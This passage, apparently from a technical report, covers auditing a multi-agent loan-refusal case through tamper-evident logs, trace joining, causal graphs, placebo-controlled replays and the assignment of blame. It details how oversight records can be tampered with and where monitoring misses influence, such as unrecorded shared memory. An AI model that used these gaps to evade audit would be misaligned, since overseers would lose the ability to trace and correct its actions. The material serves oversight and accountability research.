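| Hash chain | Changes to individual records | Someone recomputes the rest of the chain or cuts off its end |
| Signatures | Entries by anyone without the secret key | A thief uses the key, or its owner signs a new history |
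| Summary hash held by several parties | Any change to the records it covers, even by the bank | The bank changes a record before sending out the hash |

None of these measures can detect a false entry that an agent made by mistake. If the document agent wrongly reports an income of $4,500, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. The measures also cannot reveal a step that the software never recorded. References between messages help a little, because an auditor who finds a citation to a missing message knows that something is gone. But Du and Chen have to assume that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. If two agents also share a file that the recording software does not monitor, the record may be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it.

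Nian and colleagues assign level 1 to append-only storage, level 2 to hash chains and level 3 to signatures that outsiders can verify. They found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered a record that would reveal tampering. Records have to be protected from the start, because signing an old record does not prove that nobody changed it before it was signed.

### Delay, false alarms and storage

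Recording and checking every action probably adds too little delay to matter. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that some of them helped to develop. It intercepts each tool call, checks it against the rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. It also writes signed, hash-chained records. In 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of the calls. By comparison, a call to a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds.

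Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If a team made 60 tool calls per decision and the false alarms were independent, about half of all decisions would include at least one false alarm, and a busy loan officer might start dismissing them. The harmless calls in the test were simple operations such as database queries and file reads, so a bank's rate could be higher or lower. Aegis also records which agent carried out an action but not the full chain of agents that passed the task along, which is a serious limitation for auditing a team.

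Storing the record should cost little. In an invented example, the agents make 60 model calls for each decision, and the input and output of each call total 20,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models process. At about four bytes per token, that makes 4.8 megabytes per decision, or 4.8 terabytes for a million decisions. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, the bank would pay about $96 a month for one copy. Scanned documents and backups would add to this, but agents usually reread much of the same material in each call, and the bank can store it once and refer to it afterwards.

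### Which format to use

Four existing formats and guidelines cover different parts of the record, and none covers all of it.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard that engineers use to follow requests through software, is the easiest to start with. It records each run as a trace, a tree of timed steps in which each step is linked to the one that started it. Its conventions for AI set standard names for details such as the agent, the model and the tool. But recording the text of prompts and answers is optional, and many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A bank would have to turn on text recording and keep every trace. Nian and colleagues note that these traces show what each step did but not what it relied on. For example, a trace could show that the income agent started after the document agent, but not whether it used the document agent's list.

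PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium adopted in 2013, describes how one item came from another, with relations such as "used", "was derived from" and "acted on behalf of". A bank could record that a debt-to-income ratio was derived from an income figure, which was derived from a list of payslips. Extensions for AI agents add categories such as prompts and model calls. PROV does not prescribe any protection against tampering.

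Sharif's proposal is strongest on protecting the record. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's technical standards body. It has no official standing and expires in February 2027. Every record must contain 12 fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. The model's identity is optional, and the proposal has no dedicated field for the sources a step relied on. When one agent delegates to another, the record names the recipient but contains only a hash of the task, so an auditor has to find the task's text elsewhere.

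The draft is unreliable on the AI Act. It still gives August 2026 as the date for the logging duties, and it claims that Article 12 requires following recognised standards, though the article's text contains no such requirement.

Banks can use *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, a guideline from the open-source finance foundation FINOS, to decide how much to record. Of its four tiers of record-keeping, the lowest keeps almost nothing about individual decisions, and the highest keeps the full context, the agents' reasoning and records that reveal tampering. FINOS considers the two lowest tiers insufficient for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. FINOS also asks organisations to track how one agent's decisions influence another's, and to let outsiders verify the record without special access to the provider's systems.

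FINOS warns that organisations cannot fully reach the highest tier if the supplier hides the model's internal reasoning. This probably matters less than it sounds, because written reasoning often omits what led to an action. A bank with a limited budget should first make sure it records complete inputs. It could collect them with OpenTelemetry, link them with PROV's relations, and add the hash chain and signatures from Sharif's draft.

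### Keeping the record private

A record that contains every payslip and message is also a detailed file on the applicant. European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need, and Nian and colleagues admit that they have not worked out how to reconcile this with a full audit record. This is a serious problem, but mainly when the whole record is kept in one place where everyone can read it.

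The bank can redact details that no rule depends on, such as account numbers, before they enter the record. But if it removed the amounts from the payslips, nobody could find the missing $500.

The remaining data can go into two separate stores. Sharif's draft puts only the hashes of raw inputs and outputs in the chained records and keeps the originals in another system with its own access controls. A technician can then verify the chain without seeing anyone's income, while an auditor with permission can open the originals and check them against their hashes. The bank should also record who opens the originals.

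Hashing alone does not make data anonymous. If the data is short or predictable, an attacker can recover it by hashing every possible value and looking for a match, although Sharif writes that nobody can reverse the hash to recover the content. A US Social Security number has nine digits, so an ordinary computer can hash all of the possibilities, at most a billion, within minutes. To prevent this, the bank can add a long random value to each item before hashing it, and store that value with the original. Once the bank deletes both, the hash is practically useless to an attacker.

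Deletion is also simpler with two stores, because the bank can erase an original without changing the chain. If personal data gets into the chain, the bank can follow Sharif's draft and replace the record with a "tombstone", which states that a deletion took place and keeps the old record's hash so that the chain can still be checked. An employee could misuse this procedure to destroy evidence, so a second person should approve and sign each deletion.

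The bank also needs a fixed date for deleting the originals. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months, Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, and sector rules may require longer. An applicant may not discover the error until months after the refusal, so deleting the originals very early protects the bank from complaints as much as it protects the applicant's privacy. If the applicant complains, the bank has to suspend deletion for that case until the matter is closed.

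## Putting the sequence of events back together

Even good records reach the auditor in separate sets, one from each system that handled the application. To reconstruct what happened, the auditor identifies the outcome to explain, joins the records, puts the events in order and works backward to whatever could have led to that outcome.

### Fixing the outcome and joining the records

The auditor first writes down which event needs explaining and when it took effect. Du and Chen define an outcome as a condition on the recorded state that becomes true at a particular time. For the loan, the condition could be "the application's status is refused", which became true when the loan officer signed. Nothing that happened later, such as the printing of the letter, can have caused it. The condition should leave out the reason for the refusal, since an auditor who tries to explain "a refusal because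 of a high ratio" has accepted the decision agent's account before testing it.

This approach works only when the harm happens at a definite moment. Du and Chen exclude harms that build up gradually, as when a lender offers one group slightly worse terms month after month.

The auditor then asks every party for its records. For the loan, the records might come from the upload portal, the document agent's supplier, the company that hosts the language model and the officer's workstation. Nian and colleagues point out in *Auditable Agents* that no single party might hold the complete trace. Suppliers delete data on their own schedules, so the auditor should send the requests on the first day.

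Joining the records is easy if all the systems used a shared identifier. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, specifies how systems from different suppliers pass one on. Each request carries a header with a 16-byte number for the whole run and an 8-byte number for the step that sent it. The receiving system keeps the run number and replaces the step number with its own before it calls the next system. The auditor can then collect every entry with the same run number and see which step called which. This doesn't establish what caused what, because a step can call another and ignore the result. *A^2E* (2026), which describes an auditing tool built on such traces, therefore overstates what they show when it treats them as a causal record.

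The chain also breaks easily. If one supplier records only a sample of requests, its steps are missing from many runs. A system that cannot read the header's version may start a new run number, so one application looks like two unrelated runs. The applicant may also have uploaded the payslips days before the agents began. The auditor therefore needs the application number in every record as well.

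### Which event came first

Sorting the joined records by time can put events in the wrong order because each machine has its own clock. If the income agent's server is two seconds slow, its log may record the payslip list as arriving before the document agent sent it. The officer's 12 seconds between opening the proposal and approving it are reliable if the same machine timed both events. If two machines timed them and their clocks differ by five seconds, the true figure could be 7 or 17 seconds.

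*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) showed how to order events without relying on clocks. One event happened before another if the same program carried out both in that order, if the first was sending a message and the second was receiving it, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, whatever the clocks show, and neither can have influenced the other.

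Software can record the order of events by giving each agent a counter. An agent raises its counter at every event and attaches the value to each message it sends. The receiver then raises its own counter above that value if it isn't already higher. An effect therefore always has a higher number than its cause. But a higher number does not prove that one event influenced another, because unrelated events are numbered too.

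Citations between messages also give a reliable order. In Du and Chen's system, messages cite earlier ones by their hashes. Because nobody can compute a message's hash before the message exists, a cited message must be older than the one citing it, even if its timestamp is later.

Suppose the fraud agent issued its warning a minute before the decision agent proposed a refusal, but no chain of messages leads from the warning to the proposal. The warning then cannot have influenced the proposal through any recorded channel. A list sorted by time might still show the warning just above the proposal, and a reader would naturally connect the two.

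### Drawing the graph and walking backward

The auditor can now draw a dependency graph, a diagram of which message or data item each step relied on. In simplified form, the loan's graph looks like this:

```
Other payslips ($4,500) -> Document agent -> Income agent
    -> Policy agent -> Decision agent -> Loan officer -> Refusal

Payslip for $500 -> Document agent   (goes no further)
Fraud agent -> Warning               (goes no further)
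Tax return                           (no step uses it)
```

The auditor starts from the refusal and works backward, checking what each item relied on. The approval relied on the proposal, the proposal on the ratio of 42.2%, the ratio on an income of $4,500 and debts of $1,900, and the income on the list of payslips. The auditor then removes anything that doesn't connect to the refusal, which can be much of a long log. The remaining steps could have influenced the outcome, but only replay can establish which of them did.

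The fraud warning drops out in this way. Unfortunately, the $500 payslip also drops out if the auditor follows only the sources that each agent used, because the document agent's list does not rely on the payslip. The auditor therefore also has to trace each item the applicant submitted forward to see how far it got, which for the payslip was the document agent.

Neither walk finds the missing comparison with the tax return, because a step that never happened has no links. Du and Chen solve this by adding the duties in force at the time to the graph. The auditor can then find the checking agent's duty in the graph and see that no comparison fulfils it.

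### Sorting the gaps

For each gap, the auditor has to decide whether the step did not happen or the software did not record it. With the kind of audit record described in the previous section, the auditor can answer this for three of the four gaps in the loan file.

| Gap | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The $500 payslip is not in the list | The document agent's full input contains it | The agent received the payslip and left it out |
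| There is no comparison with the tax return | Markers show that the checking agent started and finished, and the complete list of tool calls shows that it never opened the return | The comparison did not happen |
| The fraud warning has no receipt | The decision agent's full input does not contain the warning | The warning never reached the decision agent |
| There is no entry for what the officer read | The workstation does not record which documents the officer opens | Undecided |

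The ordinary log alone would leave all four open. Other applications can sometimes help. If the software recorded a comparison for each of the previous 200 applicants, it would probably have recorded one for this applicant too, if there had been one. This is weaker evidence than a marker, because the recording may have failed that time.

A gap may also mean that someone deleted an entry. Du and Chen distinguish between entries that pass every check, entries that fail at least one, and messages that are cited but cannot be found. They base their findings only on the entries that pass.

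### How far to trust a link

The reliability of a link in a graph depends on where the link came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes links that the software recorded from those that an agent declared and those that a person or a model inferred afterwards. It argues that a single accuracy figure should not cover more than one kind.

| Source of the link | Example from the loan | How it can be wrong |
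|---|---|---|
| Software | The income agent received the list of payslips | An agent may receive something and not use it |
| Agent's declaration | The decision agent writes that it relied on the ratio | An agent may cite what it did not use, or use what it does not cite |
| Inference from similar text | The figure 4,500 appears in two messages | The same figure may have come from elsewhere, and a reworded message may hide a real link |

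Most logs record few explicit links between steps, so someone has to reconstruct the rest. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that first links two steps if the later one contains an exact identifier, such as a file name, from the earlier one's result. It treats matches between similar texts only as candidates. A language model then proposes corrections, and the program rejects any that involve a nonexistent item or place an effect before its cause. Auditors need to tell these three kinds of link apart, and the finished graph lets them. The researchers have so far marked the correct links by hand in only 10 runs and have not completed a full evaluation.

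*ASCon* (2026) includes a prompt that leaves the whole job to a language model, which links two steps if the later one reuses the earlier one's output, works within a goal it set or responds to it. Models may be fairly good at this. In *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026), five models inferred the dependencies between the parts of agent systems from their code repositories. All five found the main dependencies, though one model added about 10% spurious links. The researchers also added or removed up to 25% of the links at random and concluded that their method does not need a perfect graph. This is reassuring about average performance over many runs, but when an auditor is examining a single refusal, one wrong link can lead to the wrong agent.

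A graph can also look informative when its links are wrong. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) linked steps in six collections of agent runs according to the resources they used, then predicted from the shape of each graph whether the run had failed. Zhao then rewired the links at random, keeping only the number of earlier steps that each step relied on. The rewired graphs predicted failure about as well as the originals. The test was narrow, since the rewiring could not change two of its four measures, and it does not prove that the original links were wrong. But good predictions of failure are not enough to show that a supplier's graphs contain the right links.

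### Turning a flat log into a causal graph

In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a graph helps to find the step that caused a failure. Their program, CHIEF, works from the log alone. A language model first splits the run into subtasks, guided by worked examples of similar tasks. It then records what each agent observed, thought, did and got back, and links steps that pass data to one another.

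The model then describes what each subtask needed, what it should have achieved and what evidence would confirm success. Starting from the last subtask, CHIEF compares the run with these descriptions and narrows the search to particular agents and steps. Finally, it checks the inputs to each suspect step. If they were valid, the error began at that step. Otherwise, CHIEF follows the data back to the point where it went wrong. It disregards errors that the team later corrected.

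Given a complete record of the loan, this method should pass over the income agent, because its input was already incomplete, and stop at the document agent, which had received complete input.

The researchers used the Who&When benchmark and gave the models the correct answer to each failed task.

| Method | Teams designed by hand: agent / step | Teams assembled by an algorithm: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
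| Reading the whole log at once | 50.0% / 5.2% | 61.1% / 13.5% |
| CHIEF's graph alone | 37.9% / 19.0% | 66.7% / 24.6% |
| Full CHIEF | 77.6% / 29.3% | 76.8% / 52.0% |

For the teams designed by hand, full CHIEF found the right step in about 17 of 58 runs (29.3%), compared with 3 for plain reading. That rate stayed the same when CHIEF wasn't given the correct answers, but its rate for the other teams fell to 45.6%.

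The graph alone helped the model find the step, but made it worse at finding the agent in teams designed by hand. Much of the improvement came only when the researchers combined the graph with the descriptions of success and the check on inputs. A bank that has written down its agents' duties could probably do better, since CHIEF has to infer what each subtask should have achieved.

In CHIEF's last stage, called "counterfactual", the model judges what would have happened but reruns nothing. The researchers acknowledge that an invented link can carry through to the diagnosis. FAMAS, an older method that replays each run repeatedly, found the right step in 41.4% of the runs by hand-designed teams and used nearly eight times as many tokens as CHIEF.

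### When only the text survives

Sometimes the records are gone, or someone has copied the agents' text into an email without them. For these cases, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking the text itself, a method called implicit execution tracing. It slightly shifts how likely each agent's model is to choose each token, in a pattern set by that agent's own secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can test which agent's pattern best fits each stretch of text, and so find where one agent's writing ends and another's begins.

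With four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The researchers also removed all agent names from failed runs in Who&When and tried to identify the agent responsible for the failure. They succeeded in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the marks and in at most 4.2% without them. Identifying the responsible agent is much harder than recognising who wrote a passage, and even with the names in place, the success rate on marked text was only 33% to 54%.

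The marks show the order of passages in the final text, but not which agent sent a message to which. The method works only if the agents used it when they wrote and someone kept the keys, so it cannot help with cases from before it was adopted. A bank that uses a hosted model would usually need the supplier to add the marks. Rewriting the text weakens them. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered the share of correctly assigned tokens by more than five percentage points. The researchers did not test deliberate removal or forgery.

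In the loan case, the method might identify who wrote each paragraph of a surviving report. It could not trace a figure such as $4,500, which is too short to carry a recognisable pattern. It also could not reveal the missing payslip, because text that an agent left out has no pattern to detect.

### Influence through shared memory

Agents can influence one another without exchanging messages. Many teams keep notes in a shared memory or work on the same database. One agent writes an entry, and another reads it hours later, perhaps while handling a different applicant. Suppose an agent had once noted that tax returns from the bank's portal were unreadable. The checking agent might have skipped the comparison because of that note, and the auditor would find no message about it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues warn that material from one user can be applied to another in this way even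 when nobody is attacking the system.

A database entry may also change after an agent reads it. Zhao gives the example of a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and confirms it after the price has changed. Every step runs in the right order, but the confirmation relies on an outdated price. If the database keeps only the latest value, the auditor cannot see what the agent read.

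Du and Chen measured how much an auditor can miss when agents influence each other through unrecorded channels. In simulated incidents, they moved 31% of the coordination between agents to such channels. This hid 0.157 of the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1, but their method never assigned anyone too much responsibility in 1,200 trials. The loss in a real bank would depend on how much its agents share.

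To make this influence visible, the software has to treat writing to shared memory like sending a message, and reading from it like receiving one. It also has to keep every version of an entry and record which version each agent read, so that the auditor can link the agent that wrote a note to the agent that read it, and follow that link when tracing back from the refusal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that without version numbers, the auditor can only infer which entry replaced which.

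## Testing which step changed the outcome

The dependency graph shows which steps could have led to the refusal. To find out which of them did, the auditor can replay the run many times with one step changed and compare the results with replays that keep the original step.

### How a replay works

In the loan case, the auditor might test the document agent's handoff as follows.

1. Choose the outcome to count. Here it is the decision agent's proposal, because nobody can rerun the loan officer.
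2. Restore the state just before the handoff, including the applicant's papers, the agents' instructions and the databases they use.
3. Replace the list of payslips that adds up to $4,500 with one that adds up to $5,000.
4. Let the same agents continue on their own until they propose an outcome.
5. Repeat this many times and count the approvals.
6. Run the same number of placebo replays, which restart from the same point with the original list.

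Suppose that 18 of 20 runs with the full list end in a proposal to approve the loan, and 1 of 20 placebo replays does. The effect of the change is the difference between the two rates:

```
effect = approval rate with the changed step − approval rate with the original step
       = 18/20 − 1/20
       = 0.90 − 0.05
       = 0.85, or 85 percentage points
```

The auditor can also read the three runs that were exceptions to find out why they ended differently. In the placebo replay that ended in approval, the checking agent may have compared the income with the tax return this time. In the two replays that ended in refusal despite the full list, the fraud agent's warning may have reached the decision agent.

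The replacement list should contain only what the document agent could have extracted from the papers it had. If the auditor added a note that the true ratio is 38%, the later agents would be working with an answer that nobody had on the day. Canale and Soulis enforce a similar rule in their benchmark, ReplayRCA. They delete any free-text explanation from the replacement action so that the model proposing it cannot pass instructions to the agent.

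The auditor should also alternate between changed and placebo runs. If all the placebo runs took place on Monday and all the changed runs took place after the supplier updated its model on Tuesday, the update could account for any difference between them.

### How certain the result is

With only 20 runs of each kind, chance could have moved both rates. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a percentage, suits small samples because it remains sensible close to 0% and 100%. At the usual 95% level it runs from 69.9% to 97.2% for 18 of 20, and from 0.9% to 23.6% for 1 of 20. A method by the statistician Robert Newcombe combines the two into an interval for the effect:

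```
lower limit = 0.85 − √((0.900 − 0.699)² + (0.236 − 0.050)²) = 0.58
upper limit = 0.85 + √((0.972 − 0.900)² + (0.050 − 0.009)²) = 0.93
```

The effect is therefore probably between 58 and 93 points. Even the lower limit is far from zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Five runs of each kind would have given much weaker evidence. If all five changed runs and one of the five placebo replays ended in approval, the interval would run from 19 to 96 points.

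The interval covers only chance variation between runs. It does not account for differences between the replay and the original conditions, such as a change the supplier has made to the model. It also does not prove that the payslip was the only thing that mattered, or that the bank should have approved the loan. If the fraud warning went missing in most runs of both kinds, the test provides little evidence of what the bank would have done with the payslip and the warning together.

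The auditor should choose in advance which steps to test. If they test all 60 steps of a run and none had any effect, about three would still be expected to appear significant at the 95% level by chance. Testing one step costs little compared with a complaint or a lawsuit. If a decision takes 60 model calls, running it 40 times takes at most 2,400 calls.

### Why an ordinary rerun is not enough

A bank might prefer simply to resubmit the application. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of rerun on 536 failures by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. The researchers restarted each task from the beginning up to three times, without any guidance, and only 6.90% of the failures became successes. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

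A different result on a rerun is therefore weak evidence about the original decision, whichever way the result changes. A rerun can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. On a rerun, the system gave the accepted answer, 30%, but reported that it had relied on general weather patterns because it had never found the data.

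Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to test a change at one step of a run while keeping the earlier steps fixed. It restarts the system and answers each call to a model or tool with the result saved from the original run. If a request does not match the saved one, the replay stops. At the chosen step, SymTrace applies the change and the agents continue live. When a model chose a suspicious step and wrote a repair instruction for it, a single replay repaired 20.15% of the failures. Intervening at a random step repaired 3.73%. The experiment tested the choice of step and the instruction together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

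The random steps were a useful comparison, but they were not placebo replays, which keep the original step unchanged. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, an auditor could have credited those successes to whatever correction was being tested.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of three replacements turns failure into success, and uses no placebo. By this test, it repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failures. But if runs recover by chance 5% of the time, as in the loan example, at least one of the three replacements would succeed in 14% of tests (1 − 0.95³), even if the step had nothing to do with the failure. In a run of 60 steps, the method would wrongly flag eight or nine.

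CausalFlow reruns later steps only where software exists that can execute them. On three of its four benchmarks, including one on medical questions, a model predicts the outcome instead. An auditor should treat such a prediction as a suggestion for what to replay, since it comes from another model and not from a rerun.

### How well models find steps worth changing

ReplayRCA uses the difference between changed and placebo runs to score models that diagnose failures. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. A program checks the final state down to the cent. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered from after a restart.

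Each of 13 models received the whole failed run, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from that action and five times from its own original action. The highest-scoring model, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 points (interval 40 to 63), and the lowest-scoring model raised it by 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Anthropic models ran below their highest reasoning effort, which lowered one model's score by 15.2 points.

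Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because some runs contained several independent mistakes and each model could change only one action. When Canale and Soulis asked one model twice about the same failures, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. An auditor probably gains more by replaying several candidate steps than by looking for the model that best identifies a single step.

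In a separate test, five models watched runs as they happened and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, before the agent carried it out. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 45.2 points, close to the top, when it reviewed the 62 failures afterward, but it scored 30.6 when it watched them live, the lowest of the five. It often stepped in early to make the agent read a document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models tested both ways had no clear gap between their two scores. A bank that finds a model useful for audits should still test it separately before relying on it to warn loan officers.

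These results come from single agents, mostly small models, in one simulated business. A team of agents has more points where an error can occur, and a bank auditor rarely has a program that can calculate the correct outcome to the cent.

### Drawing a step again

Replacing a step with a correct one shows whether the error mattered, but not how often the agent makes it. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reruns the step with the same information and no correction. In the loan case, the auditor would give the document agent the same papers 20 times. If the agent included the $500 payslip in 19 runs, the original omission was probably a rare mistake. If it left the payslip out every time, it may have left out payslips for many other applicants too.

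Rerunning a step can miss a systematic error. If a document agent always drops the payslip, every rerun will lead to the same refusal, so the step will appear to have no effect. An auditor should therefore also test a corrected version of the step.

Shah also points out that redrawing an early step changes the later ones. Suppose the auditor redraws a harmless message from the fraud agent. The checking agent also starts afresh, and may happen to open the tax return. Replacing the fraud agent's message would then seem to have saved the application. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which is the last point at which a new attempt still rescues the run. A placebo replay addresses the problem more directly, because the later steps vary in both sets of runs.

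### Steps that matter together

The loan refusal would not have happened without both the dropped payslip and the missing comparison with the tax return, so testing each omission separately could show an effect of 80 or 90 points for each. These effects cannot be added, because their sum would exceed 100.

Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide the effect among interacting steps. The method adds the original steps back one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the chance of a bad outcome.

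In one of Shah's artificial examples, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each does so in 30% of runs. If both steps are left to chance, 9% of outcomes are bad. Making one step always go wrong raises this by 21 points to 30%, and making the other always go wrong too raises it by another 70 points to 100%. The value of each mistake is its average effect across the possible orders of adding them. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each has a value of (21 + 70) / 2 = 45.5 points, and together they account for the total effect of 91 points. Shah's software estimated the two values at 44 and 45 points, and the value of an irrelevant third step at about zero.

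The number of combinations doubles with each added step, so the software tries only a sample. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial models with known answers. The values measure how much the outcome depended on each step, which is not the same as fault.

Sometimes correcting any single step leaves the outcome unchanged. If two agents each made an error serious enough to get an application refused, correcting only one would not reverse the refusal. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that replays single steps first, then pairs. A run of 60 steps has 1,770 pairs, which is too many to test 20 times each, so the method uses the dependency graph to select pairs. The two steps in each pair must be by different agents, not depend on each other, and feed into the same later step. If the graph lacks a link, the method may miss the pair that caused the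 outcome.

### Exact and statistical replay

In an exact replay, an unchanged run repeats the original to the last character. Du and Chen list the conditions for this in a team of agents. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, must be the same as in the original run. The tools and simulated surroundings must start from the same state and use the same random numbers. The server must process one replay at a time and do nothing else. A busy server handles many requests together, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences that sometimes change a word.

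Outside suppliers rarely offer the conditions needed to reproduce a model's answers. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, which reproduced none of four answers. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34. The hosted sample is tiny, but the result agrees with other findings about hosted models.

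With a hosted model, the auditor can usually do only a statistical replay, which compares rates over many runs, as in the loan example. The replay can show that restoring the payslip makes approval much more likely, but not that this particular application would have been approved at the time.

Even on the bank's own computers, a restored state may lack information needed to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. Five copies restored from each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original.

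An auditor who compared the copies only with one another would have trusted them. Comparing final results would not have exposed the problem either, because the final result never differed. The auditor has to compare a placebo replay with the original record, step by step. This test used no language model, so it does not show how much such differences would change an agent's decisions.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in a simulated set of everyday apps. Only 42 replays matched the original runs under strict checks of the printed output, database changes and final verdict. Most of the 29 mismatches were harmless differences in the text about when a login expired, but four replays left different data in the database. When Liu and Lu reset the random numbers before each step, 68 replays matched.

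In another run, two replays passed all the checks but held different login tokens, the codes that identify a user to an app. When Liu and Lu gave both a further task, only one could save its changes. A replay that matches the original up to the changed step may therefore still continue differently from how the original would have.

### When the original conditions are gone

Saved tool results work only while the agents make the same queries as in the original run. After the auditor changes a step, an agent may make a new query that has no saved result. SymTrace then calls the live tool, whose response may have changed since the original run. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

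| What the auditor cannot restore | Test that remains | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output of a hosted model that is still available | Repeated runs and placebo replays | What would have happened in this one case |
| A hosted model that has changed or been withdrawn | The same comparison with its successor | Whether the old model would have reacted in the same way |
| A live database that has moved on | Saved answers, or a backup from the day of the decision | What the agents would have found with a query that neither covers |
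| A payment, letter or credit check | A simulated tool that confirms the action without carrying it out | How the outside world would have responded |
| A person's decision | Giving the file to other loan officers who do not know the outcome | What this officer would have done |

A successor model is acceptable for replays only if its placebo replays still produce the original outcome most of the time. If the successor's checking agent always opens the tax return, nearly every placebo replay will end in approval. The payslip will then seem to make no difference, although it may have decided the outcome with the old model. A bank that runs its own models can avoid this problem by keeping the old version.

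The auditor must simulate actions that have real consequences. A second request to a credit bureau could lower the applicant's score, and a second payment would cost real money. Shah excludes real tools with such side effects from the method. Simulating these actions takes little away from the loan audit, because the outcome being counted is a proposal, which the agents reach before anyone sends a letter.

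Even if the auditor cannot rerun anything, they can recompute the steps that follow fixed rules. With all the payslips included, the ratio falls to 38%, which is within the bank's limit. This proves that the stated reason for the refusal was wrong, but not that the team would otherwise have proposed approval.

### Whether a repair identifies the cause

The most serious objection to replay is that a step that could have repaired the outcome may not be the one that caused it. If the auditor replaced the decision agent's proposal to refuse with "approve", the outcome would change in every run, even if the refusal was fully justified. A large effect therefore does not by itself show that anything was wrong with the step.

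Canale and Soulis accept this. In their example, an agent skips the company's policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund would work, and their score gives credit for either one. They argue that someone running a system mainly needs to know which correction works, and that a study of why agents fail also needs other evidence.

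Those who want a single cause can add a rule for choosing among the repairs. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows Who&When and chooses the earliest one. A model given the right answer starts at the beginning of the run and proposes a small correction at each step until one succeeds. For the loan, this rule again selects the document agent. Shah's rule favours the latest effective step, so it could select the checking agent or the decision agent. The choice between the two rules is a convention that further replays cannot settle.

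Replay can improve scores on existing benchmarks only to a limited extent. When Chen and colleagues let a model check its guesses by rerunning parts of a failed run, it named the step the benchmark accepts as the answer in 33.3% of cases, up from 30.3%. That step is sometimes a later check that missed the error, so the benchmark marks a model wrong if it instead names an earlier step where a repair would have worked.

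Auditors still need replay, although the objection is correct about what it can prove alone. An auditor who relies on reading may blame a step that looks bad but made no difference. Replay can show that the step had no effect, or at least only a small one. It can also confirm that a proposed fix would work before the bank applies it to thousands of other applications.

To find what went wrong, the auditor should test only changes that an agent's duties required. The decision agent was given a ratio of 42.2%, so it was correct to refuse, and forcing it to approve is not a fair test. The document agent should have listed every payslip, and the checking agent should have made the comparison. Both corrections are fair to test, even though the second adds a step instead of replacing one.

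This restriction leaves out faults that no agent had a duty to prevent. If the bank's engineers never built a route for fraud warnings to reach the decision agent, every agent may have done its job. The auditor can still replay the run with that route added, but the result would concern the design of the team and the people who approved it.

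## Dividing responsibility among agents and people

Once replays show which corrections would have changed the outcome, the auditor has to decide how responsible each contributor was. In the loan case, including the payslip or comparing the income with the tax return would probably have led to an approval, and the loan officer could have stopped the refusal by not signing it.

Many methods for diagnosing teams of agents would still name only one culprit. *DCFA* (2026), for example, looks for the earliest decisive mistake, as Who&When does, because that is the most useful one to fix. An engineer may well want a single answer, but if an audit named only the document agent, the bank would have no reason to ask why the checking agent skipped its comparison or why the officer took only 12 seconds.

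### Where the usual test of cause fails

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. This but-for test works for the loan refusal as it happened, but Halpern (2014) describes cases in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* where it gives the wrong answer.

Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone is enough to burn it down. By the but-for test, neither caused the fire, because the other would have started it anyway.

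The test also fails when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw is clearly the cause, but without it, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

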